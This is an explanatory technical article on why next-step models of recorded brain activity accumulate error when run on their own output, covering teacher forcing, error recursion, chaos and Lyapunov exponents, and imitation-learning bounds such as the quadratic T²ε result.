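# Compounding error when models of recorded brain activity run on their own output

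## From brain recordings to a model that runs on its own

A next-step model of brain activity is a statistical model that predicts the next fraction of a second of neural activity from a stretch of recorded activity. Neuroscientists use such models for short forecasts, for instance to make up for processing delays in a brain–computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands for a machine. A next-step model can also run without new recordings by adding each prediction to its input and then predicting the next moment, and it can repeat this indefinitely. Researchers call this a rollout, or say that the model is free-running or runs in closed loop.

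In a rollout, a wrong prediction becomes part of the input to later predictions, because no recorded data replaces it as it would in forecasting. Error that grows this way is called compounding error. How long a simulated brain could run depends largely on how fast this error grows and on what, if anything, corrects the simulation.

### What the recordings contain

Electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. They time spikes to about a millisecond but detect only nearby cells, so one experiment yields hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Modelers usually cut time into bins and count each neuron's spikes in each bin. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) combines 105 recording sessions from mice, with about 89,800 neurons overall and at most 1,998 recorded at once, in 50-millisecond bins. The sessions in one of its two datasets last about two hours,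 or roughly 144,000 bins each.

Calcium imaging covers many more cells. A microscope films neurons carrying a fluorescent protein that lights up when calcium flows into an active cell. The light is a slow, indirect measure of spikes. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) filmed 71,721 neurons across the brain of a larval zebrafish for two hours, at one frame every 914 milliseconds. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest collection, with over 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice in 323 sessions, filmed at 6 to 14 frames per second. All of those neurons are in the visual cortex, and each session records only a small share of them. The group found that even with this much data, adding recordings kept improving its models, while making them larger soon stopped helping.

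The main source of human recordings is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. Blood oxygen lags neural activity by seconds, and fMRI cannot resolve single neurons, but it needs no surgery and volunteers can return many times. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) draws on a dataset in which six people each spent more than 80 hours in the scanner watching six seasons of *Friends* and four films. *TRIBE* (2025), a model trained on four of those people, reduces the brain to 1,000 regions and rescales each region's signal within every session of about 15 minutes. This routine step gives every session the same average and spread, which removes any slow change in a person's baseline from week to week before training starts.

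Eighty hours is a lot by the field's standards, but it is only about one hour in 9,000 of an eighty-year life. The survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once at single-cell resolution. Typical recordings of this kind last minutes to hours, and in every species a lifespan is at least a hundred to a thousand times as long as the longest recording. Pooling recordings helps only to a limited extent. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) counted around 100,000 hours of neural data in open archives, but the largest share of those hours comes from electrodes in epilepsy patients whom doctors monitored for about a week.

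### Training on the next time bin

The set-up of Minnick and colleagues is a simple example. The model's input, called the context window, is the spike counts of every recorded neuron over the last 10 bins, or half a second. For each neuron, the model outputs one positive number, λ, which is the expected spike count in the next bin.

To score λ against the count x that the neuron really produced, the researchers treat spikes as Poisson events, a standard assumption for counts, under which λ fixes the probability of seeing 0, 1, 2 or more spikes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true count. Apart from a term that does not depend on the model, it equals

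loss = λ − x · ln λ

If the model predicts an average of 0.2 spikes in a bin and the neuron doesn't fire, the loss is 0.2. If the neuron fires once, the loss is 0.2 − ln 0.2, or about 1.8. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total loss over all neurons and bins, which is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the recorded data (maximum likelihood).

After each prediction, the window slides forward by one bin and takes in the recorded count. This method is called teacher forcing because the model always predicts from the true past during training, never from its own output. Training is fast because a computer can process all the bins of a session in parallel, and every prediction has a correct target.

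Fluorescence and fMRI signals are continuous, so modelers replace the Poisson term with an error measure. They usually choose squared error, and minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing likelihood under Gaussian noise with constant variance. Lueckmann and colleagues used absolute error instead. They gave their models 4 or 256 frames of context (a few seconds or about four minutes) and had them predict the next 32 frames, or half a minute of activity. The models compute all 32 frames directly from the recorded context, so none of these predictions depends on another. To predict further ahead, a model of this type would still have to use its own output as input.

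In the spike benchmark, the best model trained on the first 39 sessions reached a correlation of 0.50 with the true counts, averaged over neurons with the more variable ones weighted more heavily. It did better on the summed activity of the whole population (0.76) and much worse on individual cells, where the unweighted average was 0.175 in motor cortex, the easiest region, and 0.130 in the hippocampus, a region central to memory. Some of the shortfall is noise that no model could predict. Minnick and colleagues suspect that hippocampal activity also follows rhythms longer than their half-second window. A simple model that used only each neuron's own history predicted modestly well on the first part of a representative session but had almost no predictive power on later data. The researchers attribute this to firing statistics that change over two hours. All of these scores are for predictions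 one step ahead, and the benchmark contains no rollouts.

### Two distributions from one model

Arribas, Zhao and Park (2020), in *Rescuing neural spike train models from bad MLE*, wrote out what changes when the recording stops. (MLE is maximum likelihood estimation, the fitting procedure above.) Let x₁, x₂, x₃ be the next three recorded bins and y₁, y₂, y₃ three bins that the model generates. Under teacher forcing the model's predictions multiply to the data-conditioned distribution:

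q = p(x₁ | past) · p(x₂ | past, x₁) · p(x₃ | past, x₁, x₂)

In a rollout they multiply to the free-running distribution:

p = p(y₁ | past) · p(y₂ | past, y₁) · p(y₃ | past, y₁, y₂)

Training optimizes q, but simulating a brain uses p. The factors in both come from the same model with the same parameters and differ only in the terms to the right of the bar. With a window of 10 bins, the last recorded bin drops out half a second into a rollout, and from then on the model's input consists entirely of its own output.

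Maximum likelihood training on one-step predictions does, in a sense, fit the free-running model. By the chain rule of probability, the product of those predictions along the recording is exactly the probability that the free-running model gives to that recording. But the training objective measures only how probable the model makes the one sequence that happened. It has no term for the sequences the model generates when it runs on its own output.

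With enough data and a model flexible enough to contain the true process, this would not matter. Arribas and colleagues simulated 50 spike trains from a known model of a single neuron, fitted a model of the same form by maximum likelihood, and accurately recovered the true parameters. They then fitted the model to spike trains from a neuron whose response depended on the spacing of its earlier spikes, which the model could not represent. The fitted model generated spike trains whose statistics differed from the originals. On real recordings the mismatch can be severe, with simulated firing rates that diverge. The usual measures of fit are poor at detecting this mismatch because they also condition every prediction on the recorded past. Two models with almost the same scores can behave very differently when they run on their own output.

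Any next-step model of a brain is in the mismatched case, because the recording lacks most of the neurons, much of what the animal saw and felt, and the hormones and most of the chemical signals that set the brain's state.

### The region the recordings cover

Neural activity in each time bin can be plotted as a point in space. For two neurons, the point's coordinates are their firing rates. If the two always fire together, the points fall along a diagonal line, and the corners where one fires while the other is silent stay empty. A model trained on these points learns what follows a point on the diagonal. It will also return a prediction for a point in an empty corner, but no training data constrained that prediction.

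Real populations have the same shape in many more dimensions. If a recording holds 1,000 neurons and each is simply active or silent in a given bin, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns, and a two-hour session samples at most 144,000 of them. The patterns that occur lie in a thin region, called the data manifold, because neurons drive one another and share inputs. From existing recordings, Mineault and colleagues estimated that this region has about 30 independent directions in the worm *C. elegans* (which has some 300 neurons), hundreds in the larval zebrafish and, by extrapolation, between 10,000 and a million in the mouse. The figures depend on how long the recording was and how much the animal had to do, so a mouse with its head clamped in front of a screen will show a smaller manifold than the same mouse behaving naturally.

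The manifold's low dimension makes it possible to learn from a few hours of data, but it also makes a rollout fragile. The rollout starts at a recorded state on the manifold, and each error can push it slightly off, toward inputs the model never trained on. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model trains on and those it receives in use. Here the model's own errors cause the shift, as they do in behavior cloning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions.

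### Why anyone would want to run it

The older plan for simulating a brain on a computer, whole brain emulation, starts from anatomy. In the version Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described in a 2008 roadmap, researchers would scan a preserved brain, trace its wiring and simulate the neurons. The expensive part is the scanning, which Mineault and colleagues extrapolated would cost 20 to 59 trillion dollars for a human brain with electron microscopy, although they think newer optical methods might bring the cost below a billion dollars.

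Training a model on recorded brain activity avoids the need to scan the brain's structure. Gwern Branwen's essay *WBE and DRL*, which credits an online commentator, starspawn0, was an early proposal to use brain recordings as a rich training signal for ordinary neural networks. Branwen thought a network that learned to imitate a human brain could plausibly reach general intelligence long before anyone managed to copy a brain by scanning it. Mineault and colleagues developed a fuller version that they call an embodied digital twin. In it, a next-step model trained on neural activity and behavior controls a simulated body in a virtual world. They cite large language models, which also learn by predicting the next step, as evidence that imitation can produce broad abilities.

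Many of these writers are interested in such models for safety reasons. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of about thirty researchers, describes emulation as a possible source of software minds that share human aims because they derive from human brains, and lists cheaper "lo-fi" approaches among its topics. Mineault and colleagues repeat Bostrom's argument that such systems should inherit human values and be easier for people to understand, then note that they could also inherit aggression and the pursuit of power. Others have more limited aims. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training general-purpose AI models on brain data as well as text, without producing a simulated brain.

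Zanichelli and colleagues would call most of this simulation. They define an emulation as a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behavior, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the author, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer. Recordings of neural activity contain far more information about a person than a diary does, but they have the same kind of gap, and the model has to fill it during a long rollout.

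### An average brain or a particular one

Most existing work pools data from several individuals. The Kempner Institute's *Forecasting the Brain*, which presents a forecasting model called POCO, criticizes the habit of training a new model from scratch for each animal, since that ignores whatever the animals have in common. Some groups train on pooled data first and then adapt the model to one individual. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching action films. With a little extra training, it could become a twin of any one mouse. That model predicts responses to images, so it receives steady outside input, which makes its task easier than a free rollout.

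Most proposals for modeling human brains go no further than pooling data from many people. Branwen's essay explicitly does not aim to copy any specific brain. Dan Yamins, a Stanford researcher who wants to build a runnable model of the human brain for medical research, told Nicholas Weiler in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that capturing an individual person would be "quite beyond our capacities at this point". A model of one person could be tested by giving that person the same choice, but a model trained on many people can be compared only with the spread of their answers. A rollout could wander from one end of that spread to the other without leaving the range of normal human behavior.

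So when someone asks whether a next-step model could run for a long time, they may be asking about plausibility, coherence or values.

In a physiologically plausible run, simulated neurons fire at rates that real ones can sustain. Their activity neither climbs to meaningless values (runaway excitation) nor settles into silence. The run does not have to match the recording moment by moment (pathwise accuracy). Mineault and colleagues compare the brain to the weather. Even a very good model will eventually diverge from the real system, but it can still get the climate right, which for the brain means the long-run firing rates, correlations and other statistics (statistical fidelity).

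Generated activity is coherent if successive moments belong to one continuing course of perception, thought and action. A model with a half-second window could generate an hour of activity in which every half second resembles the recordings, but activity typical of reaching for a cup keeps switching abruptly to activity typical of sleep. Its average firing rates might still match those in the recordings.

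A model's values can change while its other properties stay stable. For example, a rollout might start from a person who is patient with strangers and, after a simulated year, produce someone equally articulate and consistent who is not. Every firing rate could still look plausible. The change would show only if the model and the person were given the same choices, and even then some disagreement would be normal, because people change their minds. Value stability means that the model's choices stay within the range that the person's own choices cover over time.

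## Why small one-step errors grow

In a rollout, later predictions may shrink an earlier error, carry it along unchanged or magnify it. In a long simulation, which of these happens matters more than how large the errors were at first.

### The error recursion

Suppose the brain is in state x and the simulation is in a slightly different state s. One time bin later the brain has moved to f(x), where f stands for whatever the real circuit does, and the model has moved to g(s). The gap between them splits into two parts:

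g(s) − f(x) = [g(s) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)]

The bracket on the right is fresh error, the mistake the model makes even with a correct input. Call its size ε. The bracket on the left is inherited error, which arises because the model started from s and not from x. If the model turns a small difference in its input into a difference L times as large in its output, an existing error e becomes L · e. In the worst case the fresh and inherited parts point the same way and add up:

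e(t+1) = L · e(t) + ε

A rollout starts from a recorded state, so e(0) = 0. After one step the error is ε, after two it is Lε + ε, and after three it is L²ε + Lε + ε. Every error picks up another factor of L with each step that follows it. After T steps the sum is

e(T) = ε · (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply ε · T when L is exactly 1.

Suppose each step covers 50 milliseconds and adds an error of ε = 0.01, measured in standard deviations of normal activity. Once the total error reaches 1, the simulation is no better than always predicting the average. With L = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the old error, so the total levels off at ε/(1 − L) = 0.1, reaching 90% of that level after 22 steps, or 1.1 seconds. With L = 1, old errors persist, and the total reaches 1 after 100 steps, or 5 seconds. With L = 1.05, old errors grow by 5% per step, and the total reaches 1 after about 37 steps, or just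 under 2 seconds.

These figures assume a constant bias, an error that points the same way at every step. Independent random errors partly cancel, so with L = 1 their total grows as ε√T and takes about 10,000 steps (a little over 8 minutes) to reach 1. With L = 1.05, cancellation delays this much less, because the earliest errors have grown the most and dominate the sum.

| Multiplier L | Constant bias of 0.01 | Independent errors of 0.01 |
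|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | levels off at 0.1 | levels off at about 0.02 |
| 1 | reaches 1 after 100 steps (5 s) | reaches 1 after about 10,000 steps (8 min) |
| 1.05 | reaches 1 after about 37 steps (1.8 s) | reaches 1 after about 71 steps (3.6 s) |

If the model's one-step error is ten times smaller, with ε = 0.001, the constant-bias error settles ten times lower at L = 0.9 and takes ten times as long to reach 1 at L = 1. At L = 1.05, the rollout lasts 81 steps instead of 37, a gain of just over 2 seconds. One-step training reduces ε directly but has no term for L, so a better benchmark score does not by itself guarantee a longer rollout.

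In a population of neurons, the multiplier L depends on the direction of the deviation, and there are as many independent directions as recorded neurons. If two neurons normally fire together and one briefly fires alone, the circuit may restore their joint firing, which makes that direction contracting. A direction is expanding if the deviation grows, as when extra excitation recruits more excitation and the rollout ends in runaway firing. Over a long rollout, the direction with the largest multiplier dominates the error.

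Timing is the usual example of a neutral direction, where L = 1. Suppose a model reproduces a 10-hertz brain rhythm perfectly except that it runs 1% too fast. After 50 cycles, or 5 seconds, it is half a cycle ahead and peaks where the real rhythm has its troughs. *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?* (Esmail, Russell and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of drift in a model that continues simulated earthquake recordings for hundreds of steps. The generated waves kept roughly the right frequencies and died away at the right pace, but they slipped out of step with the true ones, and some became inverted. Because each step was only slightly mistimed, step-by-step error measures understated the problem.

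### What recordings leave out

The gap between brain and simulation can also be split in another way:

g(s) − f(x) = [f(s) − f(x)] + [g(s) − f(s)]

Here the inherited part depends on the real brain, and it shrinks if the brain damps small deviations. But the fresh error is now the model's error at s, a state that the simulation reached by mistake and that may not appear in the recording. The brain's ability to recover from a deviation helps a rollout only if the model has learned it, and a recording may contain very little information about that recovery.

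For example, the joint state of two neurons whose activity rises and falls in a regular cycle could move around a circle of radius 1. Two models both advance the state by exactly the right angle at every step and differ only in how they treat states off the circle. One multiplies the distance from the circle by 0.8 at each step, and the other multiplies it by 1.02. Every recorded state lies on the circle, where that distance is zero, so the two models make identical predictions and have the same training loss, however much data of this kind is recorded.

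If a small error during a rollout pushes the state 0.01 away from the circle, the deviation under the 0.8 model falls below 0.001 within 11 steps, about half a second. Under the 1.02 model, it grows to 1 after about 233 steps, or 12 seconds. By then, an outward push has made the simulated neurons' activity swing twice as widely as that of the real ones, while an inward push has collapsed the orbit to its center and stopped the rhythm.

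Real recordings are noisier than this, which helps a little, because the brain's own noise keeps pushing activity off the circle and the data then show how it returns. If noise shifts the radius by about 0.01 per step and the brain's true multiplier is 0.8, the 1.02 model's squared error for the radius is about 13% higher, a difference that a long, clean recording could reveal. But the model can learn from this noise only about deviations the brain itself makes. The model's errors can be in other directions, and in a recording of a thousand neurons there are many directions in which the brain's activity hardly ever deviates.

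The same ambiguity arises in studies of how animals make decisions. Neural activity might decay toward a single resting point, so that deviations shrink. It might keep a running total along a line, where deviations persist, or it might move away from a midpoint and settle into one of two states. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, note that these three mechanisms can produce indistinguishable trajectories, though they differ in the multipliers that determine whether errors shrink, persist or grow during a rollout. The researchers simulated all three and added random interventions that reset parts of the hidden state. A flexible model trained with the interventions recovered the correct dynamics in each case. Without them, even a flexible model failed to reproduce the third system's switches between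 its two states. A model restricted to linear dynamics merged those two states into one even when trained with the interventions.

The problem gets worse when a system has several attractors and the recording covers only one. Göring, Hess and colleagues proved in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) that a general-purpose model, such as a neural network with no built-in knowledge of the system, then has infinitely many solutions that reproduce the observed regime perfectly but are wrong outside it. They also trained three types of model, 50 times each, on the Duffing oscillator, a textbook system that can settle into either of two states. When the training trajectories all led to one state, all three types failed to generalize to the other. Adding more of these trajectories did not help, but training on trajectories to both states quickly did.

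An experiment by Göring and colleagues suggests that ordinary training can even make a correct model wrong. They took models that already handled both sides of a system correctly and trained them further on one side only. The error on that side hardly changed, but the error on the other side rose about twentyfold. A brain model fitted only to waking activity could lose a correct account of how sleep begins in the same way, and its one-step score would not show the loss. They found that a single trajectory can be enough to get both sides right if the modeler already knows which family of equations governs the system, but they doubt that anyone knows this for the brain.

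A simulated animal lets researchers check models against a known circuit. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a virtual zebrafish larva whose 36 neural units respond to moving patterns. They ran an automated search, guided by a language model, for programs that predict the activity. The best program beat standard forecasting methods on the three kinds of motion it had trained on but failed on a fourth, even though the search had scored programs on predictions 256 steps long. When the researchers also gave the search information about which units connect to which, the resulting model handled the new motion, and its connection strengths were close to the true ones.

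### Chaos

The errors discussed so far come from flaws in the model. But the brain's own dynamics may have expanding directions, along which small differences in state grow, and then even a perfect model's predictions will diverge from the brain's actual activity.

The standard measure is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, define the largest one as

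λ = lim (1/T) · ln ‖ J(T) · J(T−1) · … · J(1) ‖, as T → ∞

Here J(t) is the matrix that gives how much a small change in each neuron's activity at one step changes every neuron's activity at the next. It is the many-dimensional version of L. Multiplying these matrices along a trajectory gives the effect of a small deviation after many steps, and taking the logarithm and dividing by T turns the result into an average growth rate, λ. A deviation of initial size δ grows roughly as δ · e^(λT). If L is the same at every step, λ is ln L, so it is negative for L = 0.9, zero for L = 1 and about 0.049 per step, or close to 1 per second, for L = 1.05.

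A system is chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive and its activity nevertheless stays within bounds. Nearby states separate exponentially until they are as far apart as two states picked at random. Setting δ · e^(λT) equal to 1 gives the time this takes:

T = ln(1/δ) / λ

Suppose a model copies a chaotic brain exactly, but its starting state is off by 0.01. With L = 1.05, its predictions stop matching the brain's activity after about 4.7 seconds. Making the starting state 10,000 times as precise, to one part in a million, extends this to only about 14 seconds.

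A model can avoid this by contracting in every direction, but such a model is wrong if the brain is chaotic. As Hess and colleagues put it, a network that reconstructs a chaotic system must be chaotic itself or the reconstruction has failed. A good long-running model therefore has to contract toward the region of realistic activity while allowing deviations to grow within it. As in the orbit example, these two requirements apply to different directions.

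### What one extra spike does to the cortex

The best evidence on whether the cortex amplifies small disturbances comes from adding a spike and tracking its effects. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) injected tiny currents, about as large as the input from one synapse, into single neurons in the whisker region of anesthetized rats' cortex. They measured how often this caused an extra spike. A typical synaptic input raised the chance of a spike by about 0.019. Each neuron connects to roughly 1,500 others, so one extra spike should cause about 28 more (give or take 13) in the next round. If nothing limited this growth, five rounds would produce about 17 million extra spikes.

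Growth does not continue at this rate, because extra spikes in excitatory and inhibitory neurons start to cancel, and the network settles into a state where extra and missing spikes are equally common. London and colleagues tested a prediction of their estimate by triggering single spikes in one neuron and recording nearby. Over the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, firing rates rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second, close to the predicted 0.04 to 0.08. The figure of 28 is still a calculation from single-cell measurements, and the rats were anesthetized, though the researchers expected anesthesia to have little effect on the figure.

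Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to make one neuron in the visual cortex of awake mice fire a few extra spikes and filmed 100 to 300 of its neighbors. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbors fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. A computer program could identify the stimulated cell from its neighbors' activity alone about 60% of the time, well above chance, but only while the stimulation lasted. The group reproduced its results in a simulated network close to the point where each spike triggers one more on average. Activity dies out below that point and sustains itself above it.

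A network can be chaotic even if its response to a disturbance fades within a fraction of a second, because the total amount of firing can recover while the pattern of which neurons fire stays permanently different. Monteforte and Wolf (2011) showed this in *Reservoirs of Stability* with a simulated network of neurons that inhibit one another. When they deleted one spike, its targets fired slightly more, the extra firing inhibited other cells, and the average rate returned to normal almost at once. But the network's detailed state diverged exponentially from the undisturbed run and had nothing in common with it after some milliseconds.

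Their network also had only negative Lyapunov exponents, apart from the zero exponent that belongs to shifts in time. Very small deviations died out, but those above a certain size grew. So L can depend on the size of the error, which the simple recursion leaves out. This matters for models of spiking because a rollout that draws whole spikes cannot make an error smaller than one spike. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, a simulation with 3.5 million neurons, one added spike in the visual cortex changed the spiking in every simulated area in less than 50 milliseconds.

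Other results limit how far small errors grow. In the cortical network model of *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity*, one spike often set off a repeatable sequence in particular other neurons, and such sequences appeared in 94.6% of 6,000 simulations. Strong sensory input can also hold activity to a fixed course. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice as they touched objects with their whiskers. The neurons' responses varied less than the Poisson assumption predicts, and often as little as whole-number spike counts allow. A free-running model without sensory input lacks that constraint.

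Researchers have seen whole network states diverge after an extra spike only in simulations, because nobody can return a living brain to the same state and run it again without the spike. Even if the cortex were not chaotic, the forecast would still fail, because synapses transmit unreliably and the timing of rhythms can drift.

### Which standard a rollout should meet

A model of a chaotic brain must eventually stop matching the recorded activity moment by moment, and a better model only matches it for longer. The real brain, restarted from an almost identical state, would also diverge from its own recording, so it makes little sense to expect a simulation to match the recording more closely than a second run of the brain could.

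Squared error over a long rollout can rank models in the wrong order. Once a perfect chaotic model has drifted apart from the recording, the two behave like independent samples of normal activity. Their average squared difference is twice the variance of the activity, because both fluctuate. A flat line at the average rate has an error equal to the variance, so it scores better than the perfect model even though it reproduces none of the fluctuations.

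The fair target for a model is to match the real system's statistics. Göring and colleagues measure this by comparing how much time the model and the real system spend in each part of the space of possible states. They also check whether the attractors lie in the same places, whether the Lyapunov exponents have the same signs, and whether the model's largest exponent is close to the real system's.

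Short-range accuracy is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it runs on its own output. In *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) started with networks that already reproduced the long-run behavior of the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation test case for chaos. They tuned the networks further to raise the probability they gave to short stretches of data. The tuned models did better on unseen stretches, but their long-run distribution of states got worse. They also became too stable, as their largest Lyapunov exponent, which had been about right, fell far below the true value.

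Matching the brain's distribution of firing rates and the irregularity of its spike trains would not show whether a rollout treats small disturbances as the brain does. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) simulated networks of up to 10,000 neurons and varied how abruptly a neuron's voltage takes off at the start of a spike. A sharper onset greatly reduced the number of directions in which small disturbances grow, and beyond a critical value the chaos disappeared, but the two statistics hardly changed. A test of how a rollout treats disturbances would also need to disturb the model and the brain in the same way and compare their responses.

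### What the model cannot see

The model's input covers only some of the brain's neurons, over a short stretch of the past. The calculations so far were done as if the input were the brain's full present state and that state determined the next one. With partial input, two identical context windows can be followed by different activity, because a neuron outside the recording fires in one case and not in the other.

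Suppose that after a certain half-second of recorded activity, a neuron fires 4 spikes in the next bin half the time and none the other half, depending on a cell that nobody recorded. The Poisson loss is lowest when the model predicts the average, λ = 2. This does limited harm in forecasting, since the next recorded bin shows which case it was. In a rollout, however, the model must generate the count itself, and a Poisson draw with λ = 2 gives 1, 2 or 3 spikes about 72% of the time. None of those counts ever followed that context in the data. If a second neuron always bursts together with the first but the model draws their counts separately, one will sometimes burst while the other stays silent, producing a state that never occurs in the data. More training data can't remove this error if the cell remains unrecorded and the input window shows no trace of it.

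A longer window can bring such traces in, because unrecorded neurons influence recorded ones. Hess and colleagues summarize a classical result that a system's states can be reconstructed from past measurements if the number of measurements exceeds twice the dimension of the attractor. The lowest estimate for the mouse brain was 10,000 dimensions, which would require more than 20,000 measurements. A window of 10 bins from 1,000 neurons holds 10,000. This comparison is rough, since the theorem concerns noise-free systems and some kinds of model can fill in missing information in other ways, but it suggests that a half-second window is short. Esmail and colleagues found a sharp threshold in their earthquake model, whose rollouts worked only when the context covered roughly the whole interval between the arrival of the fast P waves and the slower S waves.

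*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers a modeler who already knows the equations behind a population's shared activity and exactly how each recorded neuron takes part in it. If the recorded neurons are a very sparse sample, the reconstructed activity can still differ widely from the truth, depending on which neurons the sample includes. Recovering the hidden quantities also doesn't determine how they change over time. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) draws this distinction for models trained on the current and voltage of a single simulated neuron. Quantities that change over days or years, such as synaptic strength, are hidden too, and revealing them would take a far longer window.

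Missing sensory input can distort the multipliers a model learns. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true equations of their simulated fish without the signal from the eyes. The equations were otherwise correct, but they predicted the fish's activity worse than a forecast of no change. The real circuit relaxes to rest when nothing drives it, while the recorded fish were watching moving patterns that kept their neurons active. A model given only neural activity can score better by treating that activity as self-sustaining, with a multiplier near 1 where the circuit's own is below 1. In a rollout, errors that the real circuit would have quickly damped then persist and add up.

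## How far the problem matches behavior cloning

In behavior cloning for a self-driving car, a program learns from recordings of a human driver to predict what the driver did from what the driver saw. Researchers call the learned rule a policy. Once the policy controls the car, its steering affects what the camera sees next, so a small error can lead it into situations the driver never encountered. Theorists have worked out how fast such errors can grow, and their results apply to neural rollouts to the extent that the two problems share the same assumptions.

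### Translating one problem into the other

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-step prediction as a special case of behavior cloning. Their example is a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word fragment, and the environment does nothing except append that fragment to the text. The same translation works for neural activity:

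| Behavior cloning | Self-driving car | Next-step model of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | the human driver | the recorded brain |
| State | camera view and speed | the context window |
| Action | steering and braking | the activity pattern in the next time bin |
| Transition | how the car and road respond | append the new pattern and drop the oldest |
| Demonstration | one recorded drive | one stretch of recording |

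The last column is an inference, since Rohatgi and colleagues write about text. The other theorems on imitation come from work on robots, games and abstract decision problems, so applying them to spikes or fluorescence is also an inference from their assumptions.

The problem matches behavior cloning least closely in the state. In the language example, the state holds the whole history, but a next-step model of brain activity receives only a short window of recordings from some of the brain's neurons. The set of models under consideration therefore doesn't contain the true one. Theorists call this misspecification, and much of the theory depends on whether it is present.

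A policy trained by behavior cloning can learn to repeat its previous action, and this known failure should be worse for neural models. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at yellow lights. In the training data, a driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the policy learns to brake if it was just braking. When it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. The car has a camera that shows the road, but a next-step model without sensory input runs only on its own past outputs. Calcium signals also change slowly from frame to frame, so a model that copies the last frame predicts well in training but simulates activity poorly.

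### The quadratic bound

The classic result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on states from the expert's own demonstrations. Let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over a run of T steps, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T² · ε

If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the excess would be at most T · ε.

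Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation. Assume the worst, that after its first mistake the policy is lost and pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the cost from then on is T − t + 1. Adding up over all t gives

expected cost = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ T² · ε

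With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000 (50 seconds of activity in 50-millisecond bins), the average rollout contains 0.1 wrong steps if errors don't compound. If they do, the bound is 100 wrong steps. The sum itself is about 48, because around 90% of rollouts contain no mistake and the rest lose about half of their steps on average. The first mistake comes after 10,000 steps on average. A rollout of that length (just over 8 minutes) spends about 37% of its time lost, and an hour-long one about 86%.

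An example that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit to Kääriäinen is even closer to teacher forcing. A model learns to predict the next output in a sequence from the correct previous output, with error rate ε. When it runs on its own outputs instead, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

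For the same ε and T, the formula gives about 47. It fits a sequence of two symbols in which one mistake inverts every later output until a second mistake inverts them back. In a long run, half of the outputs are wrong, although the model's error rate is still one in 10,000 on the test it was trained for.

Applying these formulas to a neural model requires some care with ε, because an action here is the joint pattern of all recorded neurons, and with 1,000 neurons an exact match is rare. Even if a model predicted correctly 99.9% of the time whether each neuron fires, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole pattern right only 37% of the time. That makes ε = 0.63, and the bound is then too loose to be useful. The brain's next pattern is also partly random, so even a perfect copy of the brain would not reliably match it.

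The sensible replacement is the total variation distance between the two distributions over the next action, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the quadratic bound also holds when ε is defined this way. If errors add up across 1,000 neurons, a total of 0.0001 means an average error of about one in ten million per neuron, so the example above makes a favorable assumption about the model's accuracy. Neural benchmarks report correlation scores, which can't be converted into a realistic value of ε.

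### Asking the expert

The quadratic bound assumes that a policy never recovers from a mistake. Ross and colleagues replace this assumption with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If a driver can steer back into the lane within a few seconds, u is small and does not depend on how long the drive is. If the mistake sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as the remaining time. They prove that a policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself costs at most

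u · T · ε

more than the expert. With u = 5 and the earlier numbers, that is half a step's worth of cost per rollout instead of up to 100.

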